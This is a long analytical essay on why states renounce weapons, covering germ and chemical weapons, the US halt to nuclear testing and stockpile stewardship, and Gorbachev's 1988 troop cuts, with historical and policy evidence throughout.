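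This fits much of what happened. In the United States, fear of criticism prompted the review, and the hope of credit gave Nixon a reason to announce the result. Soviet officials faced no comparable pressure. But secrecy explains a small programme better than a very large one. The Soviet Union put more money and effort into germ weapons than any other state, so either its leaders expected a substantial military return or the programme had backers strong enough to protect it from scrutiny. Tucker attributes the survival of the American programme after 1945 partly to bureaucratic momentum, which may also have helped sustain the older Soviet programme.

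The Soviet case shows that a state with a nuclear deterrent will not always treat germ weapons as expendable. It does not refute the claim that low military value is enough to make a state give up a weapon, because nobody has shown that Soviet leaders privately shared the American view that germ weapons were of little use.

It is unclear whether Nixon would have decided differently had he known that the Soviet Union was building more germ weapons. Regis called the renunciation naive because the Soviet program continued, a verdict Tucker found too harsh. The American case against retaliating in kind did not depend on Soviet restraint. A germ counterattack would have been slow and probably pointless however many germ weapons Moscow held, and the United States would still have had its nuclear weapons. Better intelligence would have strengthened the case for vaccines and detectors, which the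 new policy allowed, more than the case for a stockpile. But it might have made acting alone politically harder, because officials would have had to explain to Congress why the United States was giving up germ weapons while the Soviet Union built more.

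## Were chemical weapons given up because they work badly in battle?

American officials kept lethal gas in 1969 because many of them believed it could serve a purpose in battle that nuclear weapons could not. Some historians doubt that gas ever served that purpose well. If they are right, the governments that gave up chemical weapons lost almost nothing, and the claim that states give up only what they can spare easily explains their decision. But then it is odd that the United States resumed production in 1987, after an 18-year halt, and kept its gas until 1991.

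### What limits gas in the field

Poison gas harms people roughly in proportion to the dose, which is its concentration in the air multiplied by the time they spend breathing it. Weather affects both. Wind thins a cloud and carries it past the target, or back to the attacker. At Loos in September 1915, British troops released chlorine from cylinders, and some of it drifted into their own trenches. On sunny days, warm air rising from the ground lifts gas away from the troops. Cold slows the evaporation of liquid agents such as mustard, which blisters skin and lungs and freezes at about 14°C. Almost none of these effects matter to an artillery commander firing explosive shells.

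Armies also need large quantities of gas. On his military history blog, Bret Devereaux gives the example of the 1995 Tokyo subway attack (ACOUP's *Collections*, 2020). Five cult members released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin among packed commuters, killing 12 people and injuring about a thousand. No army could count on finding its enemy so crowded and enclosed. Gas barrages in the First World War took thousands or tens of thousands of shells, and the powers of the Second World War typically stockpiled tens of thousands of tons. Many nerve agents also decay in storage. Mustard gas keeps well, but an army needs far more of it.

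Protection is cheap by comparison. Devereaux puts a modern American gas mask with filters at about $270 and a protective suit at about $200, while the soldier's rifle costs about $700. No armour a person can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. Against people without masks, however, one light bomber could deliver enough nerve gas in fairly common weather to kill a high proportion of the people across several square miles. Gas therefore has large absolute military value, but it loses most of that value when the target has protective equipment and has practised using it.

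Gas hampers even protected troops, because masks and suits slow them down. The War Zone describes how an attacker can contaminate roads and gun positions, so that reinforcements risk injury on the way to the front and gun crews must either stop to decontaminate or work in heavy clothing. Germany did this in its offensive of March 1918, and Iraq did it against Iran in the 1980s. But an attacker who then advances must cross the same ground, so gas is better suited to holding an enemy in place than to advancing.

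### What gas did in two wars

Common estimates put gas casualties in the First World War at about 1.3 million, of whom about 90,000 died. The war killed roughly 9 million soldiers and wounded about 20 million, so gas accounted for about 1 per cent of military deaths and between 4 and 5 per cent of all casualties. The totals are uncertain, especially for Russia, which may have suffered more than half of the gas deaths.

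American records, however, show that gas caused slightly more than a quarter of the country's battle casualties. Only about 2 per cent of the soldiers it injured died, compared with about a quarter of those hit by other weapons. Gas was therefore a poor way to kill soldiers but a fairly effective way to remove them from a battle, since a man who is in hospital for two months cannot fight in it.

Devereaux concludes that gas was no more effective than the same amount of high explosive. Casualty shares alone can't establish this, since a weapon that caused 5 per cent of casualties may have worked badly or armies may have used little of it, so the comparison requires casualties per shell. Even if he is right, a weapon roughly as effective as high explosive is still useful, though an army with plenty of high explosive can easily do without it.

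In the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, Iraq used gas against much less prepared troops. Iranian units sometimes lacked enough rifles, let alone masks. Iraq first used gas to stop their massed infantry assaults and later to clear the way for its own attacks. Estimates put Iranian gas casualties in the tens of thousands. Most of the victims survived, while the war as a whole killed hundreds of thousands. Military analysts have generally credited gas with breaking up attacks and frightening badly equipped soldiers, but not with deciding the war. Iraq used nerve gas when it retook the Faw peninsula in April 1988, but it also had newly retrained troops and far more artillery, so it is hard to tell how much the gas contributed.

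### Gas as a weapon of weak armies

To explain this record, Devereaux starts from a distinction drawn by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Since 1918 the best armies have survived modern firepower by hiding, dispersing and moving quickly, with junior officers free to make decisions. Biddle calls this the modern system. It requires expensive equipment and extensive training, and a dictator who fears coups will hesitate to trust his junior officers with that freedom. Armies that cannot fight this way dig in and fight sieges, and Devereaux calls them static.

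He then asks how much gas adds to whatever the army would otherwise use, which is the question of marginal military value. Suppose a ton of gas does $g$ units of harm to unprotected troops, protection removes a share $p$ of that harm, and the attacker's best alternative does $h$ units per ton. The gain from choosing gas is

$$V = g(1-p) - h$$

With $g$ set at 10 and other invented numbers, his argument looks like this.

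| Attacker | Target | Harm from gas, $g(1-p)$ | Harm from the alternative, $h$ | Gain, $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | Modern | 0.5 | 4 | −3.5 |
| Modern | Static | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Static | Modern | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Static | Static | 8 | 2 | +6 |

Gas does as much harm to a static army no matter who uses it, but a modern attacker has better options. Devereaux compares the second battle of Fallujah, where American, Iraqi and British forces took an Iraqi city in less than two months, with the four years of fighting over Aleppo in Syria. Gas is the better option only where both armies are weak.

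Deterrence is a rival explanation for the same pattern. Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), an interview with Zach Dorfman, describes how gas disappeared from wars between great powers after 1918 but was used in regional and one-sided wars, where weaker peoples were more likely to suffer it. Weak armies lack masks, but they usually also lack gas to retaliate with, so deterrence and poor performance predict much the same victims. Italy's use of mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36 fits deterrence a little better, because Italy used it despite already having aircraft and artillery that the Ethiopians could not match.

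The Second World War should help decide between the two explanations, and Devereaux relies on it heavily. Every major power expected gas to be used and most had stocks, but none ever thought it worth using on the battlefield. Devereaux finds it hard to believe that morality or fear of escalation held Stalin back when the German army was outside Moscow. He may be right, but Germany had gas too, and when both sides use it, each loses much of what it hoped to gain. Stalin's restraint is therefore good evidence that gas would not have saved Moscow, but it does little to show that the Soviet Union could safely have given up its stocks.

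Devereaux's comparison with other weapons is more persuasive. The major powers that refuse to give up landmines and cluster munitions have destroyed their declared gas stocks and the factories that made them. He infers that they expect never to need gas again, and predicts that chemical warfare would return if somebody invented an agent that defeated protective equipment. However, these powers gave up gas under a treaty that also bound their rivals, so their example doesn't show that any of them would have done it alone.

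### Syria

The Syrian civil war fits Devereaux's argument fairly well. Bashar al-Assad's government was short of soldiers and guided weapons, and often dropped barrels packed with explosives and scrap metal. Gas only had to work better than these barrels to be useful, and the civilians and rebels being attacked had almost no protection.

Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 convention banning these weapons, found reasonable grounds to believe that on 7 April 2018 at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma, killing 43 people whom they could name (OPCW, 2023). The rebels holding the town agreed to leave the next day, although weeks of ordinary bombing had already weakened them. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)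 summarises the latest finding of responsibility, published in January 2026, that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces dropped at least one cylinder on a cave system near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

People shelter in caves and basements because explosives reach them poorly there, but chlorine is heavier than air and sinks into such places. Watts called this advantage access, and it means that gas could do something for Assad that a barrel of explosives could not. The choice of unit also complicates the view that gas is a last resort for bad soldiers, because Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* describes the Tiger Forces as an elite formation generally used in offensives.

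Assad's behaviour also suggests that he thought gas was useful. In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, all of which other countries helped to remove or destroy. But the government did not declare everything. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, after Assad's fall, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. Of 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration, 19 remained open. Assad's government also went on using gas after promising to stop. If it had thought gas was useless, it would have had little reason to hide munitions and even less to keep using gas.

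### Tear gas in Ukraine

Devereaux sets non-lethal agents aside, which matters for Ukraine. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found CS, a tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. Two more visits produced similar findings in 2025. The convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

Those visits confirmed the chemical but did not identify who had used it. Ukraine then ran its own investigation, with OPCW assistance, and circulated the report in November 2026. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators concluded Russian forces had dropped a CS canister from a drone in September 2024. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports the Ukrainian foreign ministry's claim that a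 Russian state company mass-produces the grenades and that the army supplies them to the front from an arsenal. The ministry also says the OPCW confirmed that the investigation met its standards.

Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy said the report depended on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The presence of CS is well established, but the case against Russia in this incident rests mainly on evidence that Ukraine gathered, though outside experts checked the methods.

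Ukraine counts more than 14,000 such incidents since 2022, about 3,000 of which left troops needing medical care. If those figures are right, roughly four in five caused no injury that needed treatment. That is a poor result for a weapon meant to injure, but injury may not be the purpose. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open.

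American officials had noticed the same effect in Vietnam. In 1969 the National Security Council staff wrote that tear gas, combined with high explosives and other lethal weapons, had made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. They thought this benefit was probably limited to wars like Vietnam. Still, the best-equipped army in the world had found a chemical weapon useful against a weaker enemy, which one would not expect from Devereaux's argument about lethal gas.

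The formula above doesn't capture this because it treats gas and explosives as alternatives. Tear gas can force soldiers out of a trench that protects them from shells. Each weapon then makes the other more useful, so comparing them ton for ton understates what the gas adds. The front in Ukraine has moved slowly for years, despite tanks, missiles and drones on both sides. An army's need for gas seems to depend as much on whether it is stuck as on how modern it is.

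The evidence for deadlier agents is weaker. The United States said in May 2024 that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The Kyiv Independent reported that the OPCW, at about that time, called both sides' accusations insufficiently substantiated. The OPCW's three later visits confirmed only CS. If Russia has refrained from using nerve agents on the battlefield, the reason could be their low value against masked troops, as Devereaux's argument implies, but it could also be fear of the Western response.

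### Britain's second thoughts

A weapon's effectiveness influences a decision to give it up only through what leaders believe about it, and the British government changed its mind about chemical weapons more than once. In 1956 ministers ended the country's offensive chemical programme and decided to destroy the remaining stocks. They wanted to save money, and they expected Britain's nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack in place of gas, with American chemical weapons as a backup.

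By the early 1960s the nuclear threat looked like a less convincing substitute for gas. If Soviet troops used nerve gas in a limited war, Britain would have to fight at a disadvantage or threaten nuclear war. In 1963 ministers approved new work towards a possible retaliatory capability, but Britain never resumed production. British officials had changed their view of when a nuclear threat would be believable, and with it their view of what gas might add, even though masks and wind limited its use as much as they had in 1956.

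### Why the United States kept gas until 1991

American officials knew gas's drawbacks. The National Security Council staff noted in 1969 that the stocks in West Germany would last about five days of large-scale use, while fresh supplies from the United States would take about 14 days to arrive. They thought the stockpile was large enough to attract criticism but too small to be effective. They also recorded the argument that, without gas of its own, the United States might more credibly threaten to answer a gas attack with nuclear weapons, since an enemy could not hope for a milder reply.

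Nixon's 1969 policy of no first use kept the chemical stockpile for retaliation, so Devereaux goes too far in writing that it resolved American doubts by taking chemical weapons off the table. The Defense Department spent the following years asking for the binary weapons that Laird had wanted, which were safer to store and transport than the old shells but no more effective in battle. The House of Representatives refused money for a binary weapons plant in 1974. A year later, estimates of the cost of replacing the stockpile with binary weapons ran to about a billion dollars.

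Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, credits President Ronald Reagan with persuading Congress to restart production of chemical weapons, which began in December 1987. In 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush had twice broken ties in the Senate in favour of new nerve-gas weapons. Mauroni, a former army chemical officer, argues that both superpowers needed such weapons to deter the other from using them, and that gas offered a step between conventional and nuclear war. He wrote this long afterwards and sympathises with the policy, but the funding record supports his view. An administration that asked a reluctant Congress for nerve gas year after year probably believed that gas had some military value, although governments do sometimes buy weapons to please an armed service or a contractor.

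Bush reversed course as president. In June 1990 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Early the next year American troops fought an Iraqi army that had gas. Bush had already decided not to reply in kind if Iraq used it, and Iraq did not use it. On 13 May 1991 he announced that the United States would give up using chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation, and destroy its whole stockpile.

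Both promises depended on the treaty being negotiated. The ban on retaliation would begin when the convention came into force, and the United States would then have ten years to destroy its stocks. Mauroni also says that Bush cancelled the offensive programme in anticipation of the treaty. Bush did make a narrower concession unilaterally when he dropped Washington's demand to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The case is still a poor example of a state disarming alone, since he acted when the main rival had already agreed to destroy most of its own chemical weapons and a ban on the rest was expected soon.

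Poor battlefield performance cannot explain when the United States gave up chemical weapons. Wind, masks and the weight of ammunition limited the usefulness of gas in 1918, 1969 and 1987, yet the United States started making it again in 1987. American officials kept gas mainly to deter or answer a Soviet gas attack, a purpose most of them had not seen for germ weapons. By 1991 the Soviet Union had changed, and as the threat of such an attack receded, the American stock became less valuable. When a state wants a weapon mainly because its rival has one, giving it up is hard unless the rival does the same, in which case it is fairly easy, even if the weapon works badly in battle.

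## Had simulation replaced nuclear test explosions when states stopped testing?

A state that stops testing nuclear weapons keeps the weapons and loses only the knowledge it would have gained from further explosions. The military value of further tests therefore depends on how much the state still needs to learn and whether it can learn it another way. The United States last tested in September 1992. Congress stopped the tests before the government had worked out what would replace them, and the president who signed the law said that tests were still necessary. The country now checks its warheads with supercomputers, lasers and small experiments, which makes testing look, in hindsight, like another thing that a state gave up because it had a substitute.

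### What a designer learns from an explosion

States tested mainly to advance weapons science, prove new designs and make sure existing weapons were reliable, according to Prager and Córdova in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* Armed forces also wanted to know a weapon's effects, such as what its blast and radiation would do to ships, missiles and electronics.

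In a modern warhead, ordinary explosive crushes a plutonium shell, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. A little hydrogen gas inside the pit then fuses and boosts the yield. X-rays from this first stage, the primary, set off a second stage. A test explosion shows whether the whole sequence works but reveals much less about why. George Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) that hardly any information escapes from inside the device. Designers had to infer even the yield, and they used computer models to work out the details.

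Most American tests were of new designs. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories also exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, but nearly all of these had just come off the production line, so testing them revealed nothing about ageing. The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* adds that there were never enough tests to measure reliability statistically. The laboratories checked whether old weapons still worked by taking some apart and inspecting them.

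A ban on explosions therefore affects the three purposes differently. For an existing weapon, engineers can freely test almost all of its roughly 6,000 components, because only the primary and the second stage produce a nuclear yield. They can study those two parts in pieces:

- At Los Alamos they implode mock pits made of metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and take X-ray images of the result.
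- In Nevada they implode real plutonium in amounts too small to set off a nuclear explosion.
- At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers crush fuel capsules to reach temperatures and pressures like those inside a warhead.

Scientists combine the results in computer models, which they check against records of past explosions. Laboratories can learn about weapon effects from the same records and by exposing equipment to intense X-rays, though they can't recreate a full-size blast. Explosive tests are hardest to replace for new designs. The National Academies accepted that without tests the United States could not certify a new design with as much confidence as it has in its present warheads.

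### How much data each state had

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Standard tallies for the other nuclear states are much lower.

| State | Tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
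| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |

The British and American totals both include 24 joint tests in Nevada. One test can also involve several bombs. The last Soviet test set off eight charges at once.

### Congress stops the tests

Russia and France had already declared moratoria when Congress took up the question in 1992. Neither halt depended on new machines for simulating tests. Russia could hardly afford to test, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that July. Senate Majority Leader George Mitchell argued that an American pause would be a fitting response and help President Yeltsin against Russian officers who wanted to rebuild the nuclear arsenal.

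On 3 August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for an amendment by Mark Hatfield, James Exon and Mitchell. The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record, banned tests until July 1993, then allowed at most 15 by the end of September 1996, mainly to prove new safety features, and none after that. The final law lifted the ban on tests after September 1996 if another state tested.

The administration objected. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* on an earlier version called testing essential to a credible deterrent. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, called the Senate's halt irresponsible, and the administration argued it needed at least six tests a year. Livermore said most of the weapons due to stay in the stockpile lacked the best safety features, such as explosives that are nearly impossible to set off by accident, and that adding those features would require tests. Senator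 Bennett Johnston put summaries of 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons into the record. None had caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but two had scattered nuclear material widely.

Miller, who then worked at Livermore, had told a House panel in March that "we are not ready today for significantly reduced nuclear test limits."

President George H. W. Bush signed the bill anyway on 2 October. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he called the testing limits "highly objectionable" and promised to seek a new law allowing a modest number of tests. A senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times that Bush had not vetoed the bill because it also paid for a huge particle accelerator in Texas, a state that mattered to his re-election (*House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*).

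So the president gave up tests that he believed had military value, for a political gain unrelated to nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the claim that no state gives up anything it values at the margin. But he accepted only a nine-month pause, which he hoped to overturn, and up to 15 tests were allowed afterwards. He gave up far less than he would have under a permanent ban.

### Clinton's choice

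Bill Clinton's decision the following year is a better test of the claim, because he could have used the allowance. *US abandons plans to test weapons* (Down To Earth, 1993) reports that his officials drafted a plan for nine tests, then dropped it when it met opposition in Congress. In *The President's Radio Address* (Clinton, 1993), broadcast on 3 July, he said that American weapons were safe and reliable, and that more tests could bring "some additional improvements" on both counts. He thought the harm would outweigh this benefit, because testing would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and other states would start testing again.

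In terms of the decision rule, Clinton judged $M$ to be above zero but smaller than the gains, which came mostly from other states' responses ($R$). Money hardly mattered, because the programme that replaced testing was expected to cost about as much as testing.

Clinton extended the moratorium to September 1994 on condition that no other nation tested. When China tested three months after he set that condition, he ordered the Department of Energy to prepare for tests (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China*, 1993), but the United States did not carry any out.

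Britain had much less choice, because it tested in Nevada. A minister told the House of Lords in November 1992 that the government shared Bush's view that the American limits were unwise (Hansard, 1992). Britain stopped because the United States did, so its halt is weak evidence of how much it valued testing.

### Building the substitute

In the July 1993 address, Clinton also said the government would "explore other means" of maintaining confidence in its weapons. Victor Reis, the official responsible for finding those means, took office in August. Congress then ordered a stewardship programme in the defence act for 1994 and set aside $157.4 million for its first year.

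Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, describe what his team still had to build. Each laboratory was to get a major new facility that greatly enlarged on work it was already doing. The planners also thought they had about ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best machines of 1993, before the last designers with experience of underground testing retired. That was roughly twice the rate of improvement that the industry expected. They put the cost at $4–5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the programme it replaced. (Miller's figure for testing is much lower, at $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, probably because he counts only the tests and not the laboratories around them.)

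*Nuclear Testing*, an August 1995 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined whether the stockpile could do without tests. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues had high confidence in the existing warheads. They based it on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types, and assumed that the United States would develop no new designs. They saw the planned experiments and computers as a way to maintain that confidence for decades, but warned that it might still decline as parts aged and factories made replacements by different methods.

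They also asked what the United States could learn from small explosions.

| Yield | What a test could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear yield | No need for it |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| Up to 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites | Useful only if tests never stop |
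| Above about 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a serious fault works | Possibly necessary one day |

Eight days later Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* complained that Sidney Drell, who chaired the JASON study, had still held the opposite view in 1992. The report does not explain the change, but the new machines can't have caused it, because almost none of them existed yet.

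Doubts about the stewardship programme persisted. When the Senate considered the treaty in 1999, Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch wrote that the programme was "not sufficiently mature" for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. The Senate did not approve the treaty. Reis and colleagues concede that the scepticism was arguably justified at the time.

Most of the convincing results came years after testing stopped. In 2006 the laboratories reported that most pits would last 85 years or more. By 2016 their computers were 200 times faster than the programme's original goal. The best models had suggested that the laser facility could ignite a fusion capsule, but years of attempts failed, partly because tiny flaws distorted the implosions far more than scientists had expected. It succeeded in December 2022, thirty years after the last test. The failures are a reason to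 be cautious about trusting models, but they also show that scientists can find a model's errors without exploding a weapon.

### Did redundancy cause the halt?

It helps to separate three things that determine what another year of tests is worth:

$$M = Q - D - S$$

Here $Q$ is what designers need to know, $D$ is what they have learned from past tests, and $S$ is what they can learn from models and experiments without a nuclear yield. This is only a rough guide, since $D$ and $S$ overlap. A model is more useful when there are more past tests to check it against.

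Suppose, using invented numbers, that during the Cold War $Q$ was 100, $D$ was 60 and $S$ was 10, so that $M$ was 30. If the United States then stopped developing new warheads, $Q$ might have fallen to 80 and $M$ to 10. Twenty years later, the new machines might have raised $S$ to 18, leaving an $M$ of 2. Anyone who measured the value of testing at that point would think the United States had given up almost nothing, even though tests were worth five times as much when it stopped testing.

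The National Academies say that concern about the spread of nuclear weapons motivated the halt in testing, and that the halt was easier because the armed forces didn't need new designs that would require tests. By the early 1980s, the designs that interested them were already close to the limits set by physics. $M$ had therefore fallen before 1992 because $Q$ had fallen and $D$ was large, with little contribution from simulation.

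The United States then funded simulation because its laboratories could no longer test and needed another way to vouch for their weapons. Clinton made American acceptance of the test-ban treaty conditional on the stewardship programme. He may have found the halt easier to accept because he expected a substitute to work. If so, the prospect of simulation lowered the perceived value of testing, even though the necessary machines had not yet been built. Simulation better explains why the halt has lasted than why it began.

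### France, and two earlier moratoria

France fits the usual story better. President François Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992, but his successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed it in September 1995 despite protests around the world. France carried out six tests in five months. The government said it needed them to finish certifying a new submarine warhead and to collect data for simulation. When it thought it had enough data, France stopped for good, signed the treaty and closed its Pacific test site. Even so, its own giant laser for simulation did not begin experiments until 2014, 18 years after the last test.

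Two earlier moratoria came long before modern simulation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, when their computers were primitive and they were still making rapid progress in weapon design. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The United States conducted 194 tests before that moratorium and 860 after it, according to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012), so its government clearly still valued testing. Each side could accept the pause because its rivals had paused too and because it could start again.

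In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally halted nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but it kept testing. He extended the moratorium several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Soviets had hundreds of earlier tests to draw on but weaker computers than the Americans. Their return to testing suggests that their weapons designers still had uses for explosions. Gorbachev accepted some military loss for about 18 months in the hope of a political gain that he did not get.

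A moratorium is therefore poor evidence that a state considers an activity worthless, especially when the state keeps the means to resume, as the United States did under Clinton. The activity's value seems to affect how long a moratorium lasts more than whether a government declares one.

### The argument over starting again

The halt to nuclear testing is one of several renunciations that governments have begun to reconsider. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explains that his meaning was unclear because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads, and some people thought he meant missiles. The US government has still not said clearly whether it will resume nuclear explosions, according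 to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

The phrase "equal basis" refers to suspected cheating. The State Department has concluded that Russia carried out supercritical tests, which start a self-sustaining chain reaction, after it renewed its moratorium in 1996. An article in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) cites this finding and says that official reports and statements also accuse China of secret tests. Both countries deny the accusations.

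Mark Schneider made the technical case for testing in a September 2025 paper for the same institute. He argued that American warheads have become less reliable after more than 30 years without tests, and compared stewardship to putting aircraft into service without flying them. In his view, the yearly certification of the stockpile has become "quasi-political" because the laboratories have an interest in the programme that pays them. He also thought a few tests would cost less than running the laser facility for a year.

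In a 2025 reply to Schneider, Miller points out that the laboratories almost never tested a stockpile weapon in the way the military meant to use it, so the comparison with aircraft describes a kind of testing that nuclear weapons never had. Scientists can measure many effects of ageing directly and compare them with the margin by which a weapon is expected to work. The laser costs about $400 million a year, while a test programme would probably cost well over $1.65 billion and take money from the work that now finds faults. He adds that a few demonstration tests would probably succeed and might only make designers overconfident. He sees greater risks in the country's fragile weapons factories.

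Miller's arguments on ageing and cost are stronger than Schneider's, but Schneider's point about trust is harder to dismiss. Miller helped to design the stewardship programme, and most of the evidence for its success is secret. He does propose an outside review with access to the secret data, and says the last one was in 1999. His change of mind since 1992 also gives his view some credibility, but his laboratory, which depended on testing then, now depends on stewardship.

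New warhead designs are a stronger reason to test than the aging of old warheads. JASON assumed in 1995 that there would be no new designs. Miller writes that the United States is just beginning to consider warheads that differ in some details from those it tested, though he thinks past data still cover them. If the United States moves much further from the designs it tested, $Q$ will rise again, and so will the value of a test.

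A general halt to testing, however, preserves the lead of the state with the most test data. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported specialists' view that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Twenty more tests each would increase the American total by 2 per cent and the Chinese total by 44 per cent. States with no test data would gain the most. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* explains that, without testing, such a state could have some confidence in a simple bomb, less in a boosted one and very little in a two-stage weapon. On this view, the United States gave up an activity that was worth more to its rivals, much as Britain did when it dropped Fulton's submarine bombs.

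The argument is weaker if rivals are testing in secret, and how much weaker depends largely on the size of the explosions. JASON thought the United States would learn little from explosions too small to ignite the boost gas. But the United States had already done a thousand tests and had no plans for new weapons. China, which has done 45, might learn more from explosions of the same size, and Russia would have little reason to risk being caught if it learned nothing.

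A state can also hide a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. In autumn 2026 the United States exploded conventional charges in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests, according to Trevithick (2026) in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

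Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, has said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. He repeated that Russia would respond if the United States or another power tested. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the test-ban treaty, told Kommersant (2026) that one major power's test could set off a "domino effect". If he is right, other states would soon follow if the United States resumed testing, and most of them would have more to learn from it than the United States would.

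## Has any state given up a weapon it valued, and what happens when a renounced weapon regains value?

Two cases so far come close to contradicting the strong version of the claim, that no state gives up a weapon it values at the margin. Nixon gave up toxins that his Joint Chiefs wanted to keep, and Clinton gave up nuclear tests that he thought would bring small improvements, but neither man thought he was losing much. A harder test uses only cases where officials showed that they valued the weapon through statements, plans or negotiations before the decision, not through what they said afterwards. Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988, South Africa's atomic bombs and America's short-range nuclear weapons all qualify. Choosing cases this way can turn up counterexamples, but it can't show how common they are.

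### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced at the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years "on a unilateral basis" (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, 1988). He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), an American intelligence assessment, compared the promised cuts with all Soviet forces between Central Europe and the Urals.

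| Soviet forces west of the Urals | Total | Promised cut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 44,000 | 10,000 | 23% |
| Artillery pieces | 52,500 | 8,500 | 16% |
| Combat aircraft | 11,500 | 800 | 7% |
| Troops | 2,424,000 | 240,000 | 10% |

Soviet officers had objected in advance. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, wanted to negotiate any cuts with the West. When asked that summer about a one-sided cut, he replied, "Why should we do it unilaterally?" The day before the speech, he warned in a Bulgarian military newspaper that one-sided steps would weaken the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Young General to Head Soviet Armed Forces*. General Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the air defences, had said in February that Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts of the late 1950s "dealt a terrible blow at our defense capacity."

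On 3 November 1988, Gorbachev told the Soviet leadership that the country spent over twice as much as the United States on its military, and that the army was taking the best scientists, factories and young people from his economic reforms. His adviser Chernyaev (1988) recorded the discussion in *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary Transcript of Politburo Conversation*. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said that no government could raise living standards without military cuts. Gorbachev also complained that nobody would believe Soviet doctrine was defensive while tanks and bridging units stood in East Germany. He insisted that the country must not be weak, but expected its strength to come from technology and better-trained troops.

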